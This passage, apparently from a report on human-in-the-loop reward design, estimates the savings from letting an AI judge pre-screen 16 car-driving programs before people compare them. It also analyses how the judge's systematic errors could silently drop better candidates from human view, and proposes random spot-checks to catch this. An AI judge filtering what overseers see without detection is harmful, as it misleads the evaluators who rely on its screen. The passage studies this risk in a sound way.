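If an AI judge first compares all 16 candidates in a generation, people can compare only the four it ranks highest, which reduces their work from 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs to 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. If each clip lasts 30 to 40 seconds, one person would need 6 to 8 minutes for the six pairs, compared with 2 hours to 2 hours 40 minutes for all 120.

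REvolve never held a full round, so its 200 judgements per generation are a fairer comparison. If ten evaluators each judged all six pairs, they would make 60 judgements per generation and 420 over seven generations. Viewing would take 7 to 9 hours instead of 23 to 31, not counting a few extra pairings with older policies to keep the Elo scores on one scale. The AI judge would make 840 comparisons, at one call each, for $8 to $84.

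Random mistakes by the judge would do limited harm. If its choices differed from people's on a random 20 percent of pairs, the best car would lose three of its 15 comparisons on average and would usually still finish in the top four. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. Suppose only eight of the 16 cars stay in their lane, all equally well, and only one of those eight steers smoothly. A judge given three images per clip can't detect smoothness, so it would pick four of the eight more or less at random, and the smooth car would have a 50 percent chance of being dropped. If the judge ranks fast, lurching cars higher, that chance increases.

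The evaluators would rank the remaining four cars without knowing that a smoother one existed. They might then tell GPT-4 that the steering needs work, even though the screen had already discarded a program that fixed it. The screen could also remove a promising failure, like the two-legged jump, or a style that a minority of people prefer. And if the judge picks programs that are all similar, crossover has fewer different features to combine.

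A random check would expose some of this. Each generation, people could also compare two of the 12 rejected cars, chosen at random, with the judge's fourth choice, which would add two pairings to the six. If the screen drops one car per generation that people would have preferred, the checks have a 72 percent chance of including at least one such car over seven generations. Checking only one rejected car per generation lowers the chance to 46 percent.
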